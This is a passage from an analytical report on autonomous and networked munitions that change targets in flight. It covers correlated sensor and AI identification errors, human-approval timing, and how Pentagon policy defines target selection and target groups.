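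His revised runs favoured joint identification, at least where false targets were common. With a false-target attack rate of 0.01 per square kilometre, munitions working alone destroyed an average of 1.65 real targets and attacked 2.35 false ones. Those that took several looks destroyed 1.85 and attacked only 0.14 false ones. When there were no false targets, the extra looks took a little more time, and the munitions destroyed 1.89 targets, compared with 2.07 for those working alone. When the false-target attack rate was doubled to 0.02, the best settings Dunkel's method found for joint attack without joint identification stopped the munitions from attacking anything.

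These results probably make joint identification look better than it is. Dunkel's software decided each identification by a random draw, with odds that depended on the type of object. A munition that looked again at a misleading object got a new draw, so the software left out causes of error that would persist from one look to the next.

### Why similar weapons make the same mistakes

Real mistakes usually have causes, and one cause can affect several weapons. If the enemy sets up a transmitter that imitates A's signal, it may fool every weapon that recognises radars by that signal. The 10% error rate could then mean that one non-radar in ten fools all four weapons and the other nine fool none, in which case requiring three votes would not catch any of the errors.

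Most cases lie between this and full independence. Suppose that in some fraction of encounters all four weapons produce the same result for the same reason, and that in the rest their errors are independent. Each weapon is still wrong 10% of the time. That fraction equals the correlation between any two weapons' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the weapons are always right or wrong together.

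| Correlation | False target if any one report is enough | False target if three of four must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.4% | 0.37% |
| 0.1 | 32.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 22.2% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the three-vote rule more than three times as likely to fail as it would be if the weapons' errors were independent. At 0.5, it is about fourteen times as likely to fail. Acting on any single report becomes less risky as the correlation rises, because the four weapons more often make the same mistake together, which leaves fewer cases where at least one is wrong.

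*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups solve problems, gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth: n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of voters and r is the correlation between them. Four weapons with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones. A thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten, so adding more weapons of the same kind soon stops helping.

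Sensor errors can come from the surroundings as well as the equipment. *When Weak Reports Matter* (2026) examines several radio sensors that track drones by their echoes. If a flat surface reflects the signal on its way out and back, the drone appears in the wrong place, and several sensors can report the same false position. One tested method for combining the sensors' reports produced 25 false detections, all of which disappeared in a control run without the reflected echoes.

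Shared software has a similar effect. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) tested an AI model that identifies things in pictures, such as bird species. Of the model's errors on new images, 94.2% repeated a mix-up it had already made on other images, such as taking a song sparrow for a fox sparrow. Four weapons running copies of such a model would likely make the same mix-up if they had similar views of the object.

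Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), every model tested got the same 823 skin images wrong, when chance would have produced about three such images at most. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied groups of models that can interpret both images and text, and argued that a large family of closely related models may be worth little more than one vote. It proposes giving each family one vote, which helps only if there are several families. All the Golden Horde bombs had the same type of seeker and ran software from the same developer, so they would probably count as one family.

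Voting can even reduce accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 language models. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer in 87% of cases. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that when errors are correlated, a vote can be wrong more often than the average voter, though never more than twice as often.

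Weapons' identifications can also become correlated when the weapons share conclusions. If weapon 3 reports a radar and weapon 2 gives that report weight in its own identification, a vote between them partly counts weapon 3's report twice. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026) modelled drones that imitate one another's reports. Even without an attacker, the reports became uninformative, and a majority vote did no better than a coin toss. The paper attributes this to its model of imitation and does not claim that all cooperative sensing has the same flaw.

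None of this research measured bombs, and its subjects (birds, skin images and legal questions) differ greatly from radars in a valley. Still, it suggests that shared errors are common enough that nobody should quote the 0.37% figure without evidence that the weapons fail independently. Planners can reduce shared errors by combining different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a signal detector, or by having a person examine the object using another source.

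This hardly matters for the swap between A and B, because people identified both targets before release and no weapon has to classify anything. For D, it may determine whether the weapon hits a radar or a truck. "Retargeting" covers several different acts, which leave different amounts of the choice to the machine.

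## The view that a person must choose each target

The strictest of the three answers is that a decision to attack covers only one object. In the earlier example, weapon 3 turns from the radio mast, C, to the radar, A, after the enemy shoots down weapon 1. On the strict view, the crew never decided to send weapon 3 to A, even if the turn is sensible.

### The argument in three steps

1. A decision to use force is a judgement about a particular object in particular circumstances.
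2. A weapon that reassigns itself strikes an object on which nobody made that judgement.
3. The crew's decision therefore does not carry over to the new object.

The view that a person must choose each target is appealing because a crew that checks that the road beside one radar is empty learns nothing about the road beside another. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes a drug for one patient has not prescribed it for the next, even if their symptoms match.

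The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supports the first step, stating that the legal rules on attacks presuppose "context-specific human judgement". In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) argues that the legal duty to verify a target attaches to the actual person or object attacked. He also examines how people and machines might divide the work of verification, so even if the judgement must concern a particular object, that does not settle who has to make it.

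### Who holds it, and for what reason

Peter Asaro comes close to holding this view in full. Speaking at UN talks in 2019 for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and scholars, he warned states not to let the complexity of military planning obscure "the meaningful human assessment of all targets". He proposed that in every attack a commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate on the nature of any target, and a quick way to suspend or abort the attack. A weapon that switched to a new radar by itself would probably not meet the requirement for deliberation.

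Most campaigners ask for less than a human choice of each target. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the British campaign group Article 36 with putting human control over "individual attacks" at the centre of the debate. One attack can include several targets, so a person could control an attack without choosing each target. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes rules for the conditions under which a weapon will apply force to whatever its sensors detect. The group would have no reason to propose such rules if it wanted a person to pick every target.

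Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, calls for a treaty banning weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. By the review's count, more than 70 countries consider a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions necessary. This shows broad support for human control, but not necessarily for requiring a person to choose each target. The United States opposes a new treaty and prefers the word "judgment" to "control".

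People who favour a strict rule have two reasons for it, one of them moral. In Human Rights Watch's *US: Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), Steve Goose, who directed the group's arms division, said humans should never delegate life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called weapons that could attack human beings by themselves "morally repugnant".

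The other reason is that a person may catch a machine's mistakes. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, assigns human control three roles. The first is to serve as a fail-safe that stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on protected people or objects.

If software improved until a seeker mistook a truck for a radar only once in a million looks, while a trained officer did so once in a thousand, the argument from mistakes would favour letting the seeker choose, but the moral objection would be just as strong. The moral objection has less force against a weapon that attacks an unattended jammer, where nobody is likely to die, although a mistake about what the object is could still kill someone.

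People can also reject a correct identification. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. One disaster is little evidence of whether people or machines are more reliable in general, but it shows that the argument from mistakes needs evidence about both.

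### Homing weapons and the torpedo

The first step of the argument gives an implausible result for weapons that armed forces have used for decades. An aircraft might drop a homing torpedo over two enemy submarines lying close together. The crew are content to sink either one, and the torpedo homes in on the louder. If a decision has to concern one particular object, then nobody decided to attack the submarine that sank, a conclusion few people would accept.

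Defensive guns raise the same problem. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. As Sari describes it, the gun detects, assesses, tracks and fires at incoming threats without operator input during the engagement, so no sailor chooses which missile it shoots down.

A defender of the strict view can reply that an anti-ship missile starts with a chosen target and hits another only by mistake, whereas a networked weapon is designed to switch targets.

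That distinction is fair for the anti-ship missile but doesn't help with the two submarines or the Phalanx, where the plan also includes letting the weapon choose among several objects. The better reply is that the people involved already know enough about every object the weapon might hit. The torpedo crew know that both submarines belong to the enemy. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used systems like the Phalanx mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. The long acceptance of these weapons therefore only modestly supports accepting one that searches a valley containing trucks and houses.

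This suggests loosening the first step, so that a person must have judged every object the weapon might strike but need not know which one it will strike. The argument still holds in that form, but it no longer rules out every change of target.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that a guided torpedo does not make a moral decision when it hits its target, because people made the decision when they launched it. They then turn to harder cases: a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They see a spectrum, and the boundary between machines that make moral decisions and those that don't depends on how much freedom the machine has to interpret its orders.

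The torpedo example shows that a decision can survive a delay between launch and impact. It doesn't show that the decision survives a change of target, since the torpedo hits the ship that people sent it to hit. The test of freedom to interpret is more useful. Weapon 3 has almost none when it turns from C to A under a rule that fixes both targets and their values. A weapon that classifies the unknown object D as a radar is interpreting a description, much as the mine does.

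Van Diggelen and colleagues also point out that people who decide in advance have longer to think, but less accurate information about the circumstances in which the weapon will strike, than people who decide at the last moment. Neither timing is always better, and the researchers recommend deciding as much as possible beforehand and keeping a way to make late adjustments.

### A swap between two approved targets

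The second step, that nobody judged the new object, is false when two weapons trade targets A and B, because people have already judged both. The swap seems to change only which weapon attacks which target.

But a judgement about circumstances can depend on the weapon and the time as well as the object. Suppose a passenger train passes close to A at 12:04. The planners approved an attack on A because weapon 1 would hit it at 12:00. Weapon 3, turning back from the mast, would arrive at 12:04. The commander approved A as a target, but not an attack on it by weapon 3 at 12:04. The larger warhead in the earlier swap raised the same kind of problem.

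Planners can deal with this by approving each pair of weapon and target. With three weapons and three targets, they can check nine pairs, deciding for each whether the warhead is suitable and when the weapon may arrive. They might, for example, forbid weapon 3 from hitting target A between 12:03 and 12:05. If every remaining pair is acceptable, a swap between them still follows the planners' judgement.

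However, the work grows quickly with the number of missiles. Cummings and Guerlain report in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* that the US Navy foresaw strikes with as many as 128 Tomahawk cruise missiles. If each had its own target, there would be 16,384 possible missile-target pairs. Nobody would examine that many one by one, so planners would have to rely on general limits or on software that applies them.

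Checking pairs beforehand can't account for a bus that stops next to target A after release, but the original weapon would have hit that bus too. Under the strict view, the bus is therefore a reason to object to the swap only if the swap makes the danger worse or prevents someone from calling off the attack.

The argument also changes "nobody" in the second step to "the crew" in the third. In the example, the crew released weapon 3 against C and did not choose to send it to A. How much is lost depends on how much they had judged for themselves. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the organisation's blog, asks whether people have meaningful control in a routine mission by an F-16 carrying GPS-guided bombs. If the crew had only coordinates and an order, they had judged little about the mast themselves. The planners and the commander made the more substantial judgements about A, and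 those still apply after the switch.

### Redirecting a weapon over a data link

An obvious remedy is to have a person approve each target change the weapons propose. Parts of such a system already exist. According to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, controllers can communicate with the Block IV Tomahawk in flight and redirect it to an alternate target. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting*, which is based on the manufacturer's announcement, describes a 2015 test in which a missile photographed an area, sent the image to a fleet headquarters by satellite, and circled until it received instructions. It then changed targets as ordered.

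According to Cummings and Guerlain, a person redirecting a Tomahawk has to consider, besides the new target, the missile's remaining fuel, its warhead type, the priority of its current target, and whether it may soon be needed for another. Their proposed display showed each possible missile-target pair with the time left to decide, in minutes and seconds. A computer could find the missiles able to reach the new target, but Cummings and Guerlain left the final choice to a person, partly because a controller might have information that the software lacked, such as an intelligence warning about another target.

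A controller has more time to approve a new target for a Tomahawk than for a gliding bomb. A missile flying 1,000 miles at about 550 miles an hour is in the air for almost two hours, and it can circle while it waits, which a gliding bomb can't do. Suppose a bomb glides for 200 seconds, detects a new target halfway, and has to begin its turn within 40 seconds. The controller then has at most 40 seconds to receive the proposal, look at it and reply. If four bombs need separate answers in that time, the controller has an average of ten seconds for each. Missiles that change targets 20 seconds before impact, as MBDA's spokesman suggested for Orchestrike, would leave even less time.

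The controller also needs to see evidence about the target. Osborn, in *Air Force is breaking through with in flight weapons "collaboration"*, contrasts weapons such as the Tomahawk and the StormBreaker bomb, which have links to human decision makers, with Golden Horde bombs, which exchange data among themselves. Emily Doucette, an AFRL engineer, told him that such weapons process information where they collect it and pass on what the other weapons most need. This suits cooperation between bombs, but a person who receives only the message "radar of A's type at this position" can approve the software's conclusion without being able to check it.

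If an enemy jams the link, the weapon's default could be to continue to its original target, divert to a failsafe location, or change targets without approval. The strict view permits the first two. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a similar default in the 2012 US directive, under which a weapon that can't complete an engagement as its operators intended should either request human input or end the engagement.

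A weapon that needs a person's approval to change targets keeps its current target if it gets no reply. If the person can only veto the change, it goes ahead without a reply, so an enemy who jams the link removes the person from the decision. Such a veto therefore cannot satisfy the strict view where jamming is most likely.

Requiring a person's approval has a military drawback. Van Diggelen and colleagues give jammed communications, high tempo and large numbers of machines as the main reasons armed forces want autonomy. Under the strict rule, Golden Horde bombs that lost contact could not switch targets to make up for losses, though that might be when they most need to.

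### Whether a few seconds are enough

Even with a working link, a person may approve a target without really choosing it. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to UN talks as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment, if any. That statement was about policy, which may have changed. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo apparently dropped the requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

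The usual cautionary example is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training. The effect of the time limit is hard to separate from that of the bad displays, but ten seconds gave operators little time to notice that a display was wrong.

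Cummings and Guerlain tested how computer advice affects the choice of which missile to redirect. They gave 64 engineering students a paper chart of missiles and targets, with computer recommendations in one trial and none in the other. The recommendations made the students significantly faster but did not significantly change their overall accuracy. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the algorithm couldn't use, which made its recommendation wrong. Those students made more errors than the students who received correct advice. Cummings and Guerlain decided that their next prototype would show the available missiles without recommending one. Because the test used students and a paper chart, it is better evidence of the risk than of how often trained controllers would follow wrong advice.

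More recent evidence is more favorable to quick human checks. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a series of aircraft as friendly or enemy from three visible features, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. The cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. In the easier rounds, where they could check the answer for themselves, they switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for comparable members of the public. When only trials with wrong AI advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

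Cadets also rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and members of the public did so in 45.1%, although some may simply have trusted their first answer. If controllers behaved similarly, requiring their approval would block many good changes of target as well as many bad ones. That may be acceptable when refusing a change leaves the weapon on its approved target, but it is less acceptable if that target has gone or civilians have moved close to it.

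These cadets also had an easier job than a controller looking at D. They had practised, knew which features mattered, and could find the answer on the screen. They did not have to judge whether a family was sheltering nearby or whether the attack was worth the risk. Ten seconds may be enough to confirm that A is still the radar in yesterday's photographs, but it seems too short for a considered decision to attack an unfamiliar object.

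Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks states to keep the speed and scale of military systems within human cognitive capacities. Otherwise, the person approving a target may mainly serve to take the blame, a risk Van Diggelen and colleagues warn of when a system gives someone a decision without the time or information to make it.

### Which changes the view rules out

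Taken literally, the view ties each weapon to one target, so it forbids the swap between A and B unless a person approves it. A looser version, which survives the homing-weapon objection, allows the swap if planners have already judged both targets and found either pairing of weapons and targets acceptable. This version still forbids a swap that sends weapon 3 to A as the train passes.

Removing C as a target is acceptable under this view because it requires no new judgement about what to attack. Re-ranking the named targets is also acceptable if people have approved each resulting pairing of weapon and target. The planners may dislike the new order, but the weapons still attack only objects that people have examined.

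The view rules out a strike on D by software alone, even if D fits the planners' description perfectly and turns out to be a radar. A person would have to judge D itself, with enough time and information to refuse. For the same reason, the view rules out a strike on E, which fits no approved description. The munition may still fly to a failsafe location or abort at any point, since neither requires a new target.

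## The view that choosing a set of targets is enough

Suppose a crew decides to destroy ten tanks parked in a field. It hardly matters which bomb hits which tank, or which two tanks survive if only eight bombs get through. On this view, people can choose several targets together and let the weapons divide them up. A bomb that switches from one tank to another still carries out the crew's decision, because the decision covered all ten. The Pentagon has used a version of this idea to classify weapons since 2012.

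### How the Pentagon defined a group

By 2009, according to Work, weapon designers were asking the Office of the Secretary of Defense how much autonomy they could build into their weapons. The Department of Defense answered in November 2012 with its first directive on autonomy in weapons. That directive already allowed semi-autonomous weapons to engage "specific target groups" as well as individual targets. It listed submunitions, the small weapons that a larger one carries and releases, among those that could qualify as semi-autonomous, so its drafters probably had in mind weapons that spread out over a group of vehicles.

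The term "specific target groups" was not defined, so it could be read very broadly. All the enemy's tanks are arguably a group, and an operator who specified tanks could claim to have been specific.

The 2023 revision closed most of that gap. The Department of Defense now requires the group to be discrete, and its three examples are a "particular" flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. It also excludes any general class of targets and any specific type, such as one model of tank. In each example, someone could identify the group before the attack, and its members are close together. An operator who selects "enemy tanks of this model" has not identified any particular tanks, and the description covers a tank a hundred miles away as well as one nearby.

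The new definition matters a good deal for networked weapons because it rules out the broadest reading of "group", though most observers considered the revision modest. Inside Defense reported that Horowitz, who led the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change". Breaking Defense reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits, and Lawfare found little difference in substance. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically, and called the new directive an inadequate response to the risks.

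In 2023 the Pentagon also reworded its definition of target selection. The 2012 definition was the "determination" that a target or group is to be engaged, and the 2023 definition is the "identification" of one for engagement. Under the older wording, a planner who loaded an instruction to attack any radar of a certain type could claim to have made the determination in advance. That claim is harder to make under the newer wording, because the planner has not identified a radar and the software will do so later. The drafters may not have intended this difference.

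### What the semi-autonomous label changes

An armed service that can call its weapon semi-autonomous avoids the special review by three senior officials. The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for deciding which weapons need that review. On the chart, a weapon that is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system" goes straight to the ordinary rules for developing and buying weapons.

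A semi-autonomous weapon still needs a legal review, trained operators and realistic testing, including a search for unanticipated behaviour, but it avoids an extra check by senior officials. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, those officials must verify, among other things, that its "target selection and engagement logic" and the plans for using it account for risks to non-targets. This logic is the main new feature of bombs that divide targets among themselves.

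The label depends on how the military intends to use a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still has to decide whether it attacks. Tan concludes that the military reportedly uses a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

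But the exemption covers only weapons that are not meant to work autonomously in any mode. If nine of the ten plays in a bomb's playbook only share out named targets, but the tenth sends the bomb after any radar of a certain type, the tenth play would probably bring the whole weapon under senior review. The review also covers autonomous weapons made by modifying existing ones, so a bomb that began as an ordinary one, as Golden Horde's did, would not escape it for that reason.

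Commanders also may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption without specific approval. A planner who loads "any radar of A's type" the night before a mission could therefore turn an exempt weapon into one that should have had a senior review. The software might be the same as on the previous mission, when the planner loaded three named targets, so an engineer who inspected only the bomb would see no difference.

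Pentagon rules must require officials to document any finding that a weapon is exempt from the review, but the directive does not require them to publish the finding. The 2023 revision also created a working group that can advise a service on whether a weapon needs the review, if the service asks.

### Weapons that divide a group among themselves

Work calls a weapon "two-stage" if a carrier flies to a group of targets and releases smaller munitions, each of which finds its own target. The US Army designed a version of its ATACMS missile to carry six such munitions up to 190 miles and release them to search for armoured vehicles, but never fielded it. The Air Force did field the CBU-105, the bomb with 40 skeets that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. One CBU-105 can attack vehicles across an area of up to 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 0.07 square kilometres.

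Some readers of the 2012 directive thought such weapons broke the policy because no operator selects the individual vehicles. Work replies that an operator selects the group, and the weapon may then destroy any target in it. He seems to be right about the text, because the definition would not need to mention groups if an operator had to select every member separately.

Work also argues that requiring a person to approve each attack would be impractical, because the skeets attack within seconds of release and one bomb would need 40 operators. He adds that a blanket demand for real-time supervision might push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. This is a good reason not to require approval for each skeet, but it does not show that every group of targets a planner might define would do equally well.

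Choosing a group of targets looks easy with the CBU-105 because the group is so compact. A crew that has checked the field has checked the surroundings of every vehicle in it, and hardly anything can drive in or out within a few seconds. A skeet could still misidentify an ambulance parked between two tanks as an armoured vehicle and hit it. Choosing the group does not prevent this, but the crew can at least look for an ambulance before releasing the bomb.

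Ships are harder to treat as a group because they move and neutral vessels may sail among them. People have long argued over how to classify the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), a US missile that uses its own sensors to find a warship. The Pentagon treats it as semi-autonomous because people choose the target before launch. Critics object that the missile's software has to pick that ship out from others nearby, possibly after losing contact with the crew.

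Under the Pentagon's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon's software may recognise a target that people selected, so much depends on what the crew chose. If they chose only one destroyer and the missile finds it, the software has done this. If the missile instead hits a cruiser sailing beside the destroyer, that is a mistake, but the same hit would be a success if the crew had chosen the whole flotilla.

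This gives planners a reason to define groups broadly, because some hits that would be errors with a smaller group are permitted with a larger one. The directive's condition that the acquisition basket should contain only selected targets limits this a little. But the crew meets that condition automatically if the group includes every ship in the basket.

### A list of three targets

In the earlier example, planners named a radar (A), a missile launcher (B) and a radio mast (C) before release. They do not need to argue that these three different objects form a group, because they selected each target individually and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers that too. The definition also expressly allows such a weapon to prioritise selected targets by itself, so a rule that drops C after the enemy shoots down a weapon fits comfortably within it.

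Whether weapon 3 may leave C and strike A is less clear, since the crew released it only against C. The answer may depend on whether the three bombs count as one weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary, which Work quotes, defines a weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons" together with the people and equipment it needs. Three bombs that share data could well be one system released against three targets. If each bomb counts as a separate system, planners can get the same result by selecting all three targets for every bomb. In either case, they should do this before release, so that nobody has to decide afterwards what the crew's choice covered.

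A list of targets can still fail to record what people decided. For example, two electricity substations might supply both an enemy headquarters and a hospital, and either one alone could keep the hospital running. A commander might approve an attack on either substation but not on both. Both would be on the list, so a weapon that checks only the list could turn towards the second substation after another weapon has destroyed the first.

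Approving the two substations separately, as the strict view requires, would not prevent this either, because the commander objects to hitting both. With ten targets, there are 1,023 combinations of one or more, so planners could not realistically examine them all. They could load a rule that forbids the few combinations they know to be harmful, such as hitting both substations. Choosing a listed set of targets is enough if people have also considered the effects of hitting them together.

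### Any radar in the valley

D, the pop-up target of A's type, was not on the list. The planners had described only its type. Under the 2023 definition, a type of target is not a specific target group, so the planners did not select D just by describing its type.

A planner might answer that "radars of A's type in the valley" is a narrower category than all radars of that type. The valley has boundaries and can contain only a limited number of radars, so perhaps they form a discrete group.

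Every weapon has a limited range, so if a boundary were enough to turn a type into a group, "any enemy tank this missile can reach" would be a group, and the Pentagon's exclusion of types would exclude almost nothing. Work's classification also counts against the planner, because he classes LOCAAS as autonomous even though it hunted for approved types of target inside a fixed box.

Descriptions can still be useful for referring to a group that people have already found. If a drone is watching eight trucks on a mountain road, a planner might tell the weapons to attack "the trucks on this road between 12:00 and 12:05". That description works like a list of the eight trucks as long as no other trucks turn up. In the valley example, the planners have not found the radars and may not know whether there are any.

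None of this forbids an attack on D. Horowitz imagines a commander authorising a future uncrewed aircraft to attack enemy bombers, which it then identifies and fires missiles at. Nobody chooses which bombers, but he thinks the commander has still exercised human judgment and remains accountable. Under US policy, a weapon designed to attack described targets would need the senior review unless it fell under another exemption. A weapon gets lighter scrutiny if a person chooses the group of targets, but the policy also allows other ways of exercising judgment.

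### Whether people can select a pop-up target in advance

The Air Force says that Golden Horde weapons attack only targets or groups that an operator chose during mission planning, yet the bombs identified a pop-up target in February 2021. Both can be true, because planners may already know about a target that is new to the weapons.

For example, intelligence officers may know that a particular radar is hidden in a wood with its transmitter off. Planners select that radar, and the weapons detect it when its crew switches it on. Or planners may select a battery of four launchers after finding only three. If the fourth appears beside the others, it is part of the battery they selected. In both examples, a person chose the object, or the group it belonged to, before any weapon detected it.

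If planners loaded only a target type and a priority, they had not chosen a set of specific targets. AFRL has not said whether they did this for the February target.

Work makes the rule on pop-up targets look stricter than it was. He quotes a passage of the 2012 directive that barred semi-autonomous weapons from engaging targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". That passage covered only weapons on uncrewed platforms, and only when communications were poor or lost. It probably never applied to bombs released from an F-16 with a pilot aboard, and the Pentagon dropped it in 2023. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires an operator to have selected the target or group of targets.

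That definition does not require the selection to come before release. In the May 2021 flight, a ground station sent the bombs a new target. That flight meets the definition if a person chose the target and that person counts as an operator. Swaps between known targets also meet it. The February flight meets it only if people had selected the pop-up target or its group, and preloading a target type would no longer be enough.

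The Air Force had a better case in 2021 than it would have now, because the 2012 directive, then in force, did not exclude types. It may also never have had to defend the label to reviewers, since the senior review comes only after prototyping and Golden Horde never became a regular programme.

### The tanks that scatter

Tan describes a case in which people choose a proper group of targets but the weapons lose it. A reconnaissance aircraft detects a formation of enemy tanks. Twenty minutes later, a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it, but when the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. Tan asks whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and thinks this would arguably break the link to the original human judgment.

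If the tanks can drive at 40 km/h, then in 20 minutes each could get up to 13.3 km from where the aircraft saw it. The tanks could then be anywhere in a circle of about 560 square kilometres (π × 13.3²). This area is about 8,000 times what one CBU-105 can cover and more than three times the box that LOCAAS could search. According to Work, Pentagon leaders decided against fielding LOCAAS because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong objects was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches.

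The circle is an upper limit, because tanks looking for cover may stop in the first wood they reach, and rivers or hills will block some routes. But Tan's 20 minutes cover only the time up to the launch, so the drones' flight time must be added.

If other tanks of the same model are in the area, position no longer shows which ones belonged to the formation. Suppose the formation had ten tanks, and the surrounding country has one other tank of that model per 28 square kilometres. Suppose also that the drones recognise the model perfectly and are equally likely to come across any tank in the circle.

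| Minutes since detection | Area the tanks could have reached | Other tanks in that area, on average | Share of tanks there that belonged to the formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 km² | 1.25 | 89% |
| 10 | 140 km² | 5 | 67% |
| 20 | 560 km² | 20 | 33% |
| 30 | 1,260 km² | 45 | 18% |

The area grows with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay quadruples it. After 20 minutes, two-thirds of the tanks in the area would be ones nobody had selected, even though the drones had made no error in recognising the model. If there were no other tanks in the area, every tank there would be a selected one, however far the formation spread. Whether the area contains only selected tanks therefore depends partly on what else is nearby, which the brigade may not know.

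If every tank in the circle belongs to the enemy, a commander might not care which one is destroyed, since a tank from another unit may be just as useful a target. That is reasonable, but it is a different decision. The commander would be authorising attacks on any enemy tank of that model in the area, and the Pentagon's definition does not treat those tanks as a specific group. The difference could also matter in practice, because both sides may use the same model, or one of the other tanks may be next to a school that the reconnaissance aircraft never saw.

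The commander's choice is also ambiguous. If the commander chose these ten tanks, all ten are still selected after they scatter, and the drones only have to recognise them. If the commander chose the formation, there may be nothing left to attack once it scatters. An eleventh tank that joins the column after the commander approves the strike would be included only if the choice was of the formation. Tan's example uses the Pentagon's phrase, "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and which reading is right is not clear from the glossary.

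Keeping the tanks under observation would solve much of this. If the reconnaissance aircraft follows each tank from detection and passes its track to the drones, the drones do not have to guess from position which tank is which. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to track targets by itself. Tracks can go wrong when two tanks drive into the same wood and one comes out, so the drones would need a rule for when a track is too doubtful to use. Without tracks, a person could look at the scattered tanks again and select new targets, or the brigade could call off the strike.

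Tan suggests that the Pentagon clarify how closely connected the members of a group must be. He writes that the Pentagon's examples could imply that broad categories such as "any armored vehicle" are not specific enough. The glossary is firmer and excludes classes and types outright. But it does not cover how far apart the members of a group can be, or how long a selection lasts once they separate.

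### The order to revise the directive

The Pentagon can answer such questions when it updates the directive. The June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave it 90 days to do so, until 3 September. The White House wanted the update to reflect how quickly AI is developing and to respect the chain of command. It did not mention target groups or ask for any change to the definitions.

The memorandum also orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean a lighter review for autonomous weapons. But it requires the AI they adopt to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A bomb that nobody can communicate with after release might not meet that standard, however carefully people had chosen its targets. The Pentagon could reasonably apply the standard to the whole operation instead, or decide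 that preset rules are AI only in a loose sense.

A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a hurried update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that allies might respond to such an incident by restricting US access to bases or airspace, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June. None was about the definition of a target group, although loosening that definition would let more weapons avoid the senior review even if the review itself did not change.

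Gallego had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week. A Pentagon official told the outlet that a human operator had always been "in the loop" under the directive, which does not contain that phrase. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported that the Senate's draft defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. If Congress keeps the Pentagon's categories, the semi-autonomous label might then exempt a weapon from some legal duties as well. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he expected the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to protect the human role in decisions to use force.

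Others want broader definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. For networked bombs, this would shift attention to the program that assigns targets, which may run across several bombs at once. Tan expects weapons to become parts of larger networks and thinks this could strain definitions that focus on the single weapon. Neither change would by itself determine whether scattered tanks remain a group.

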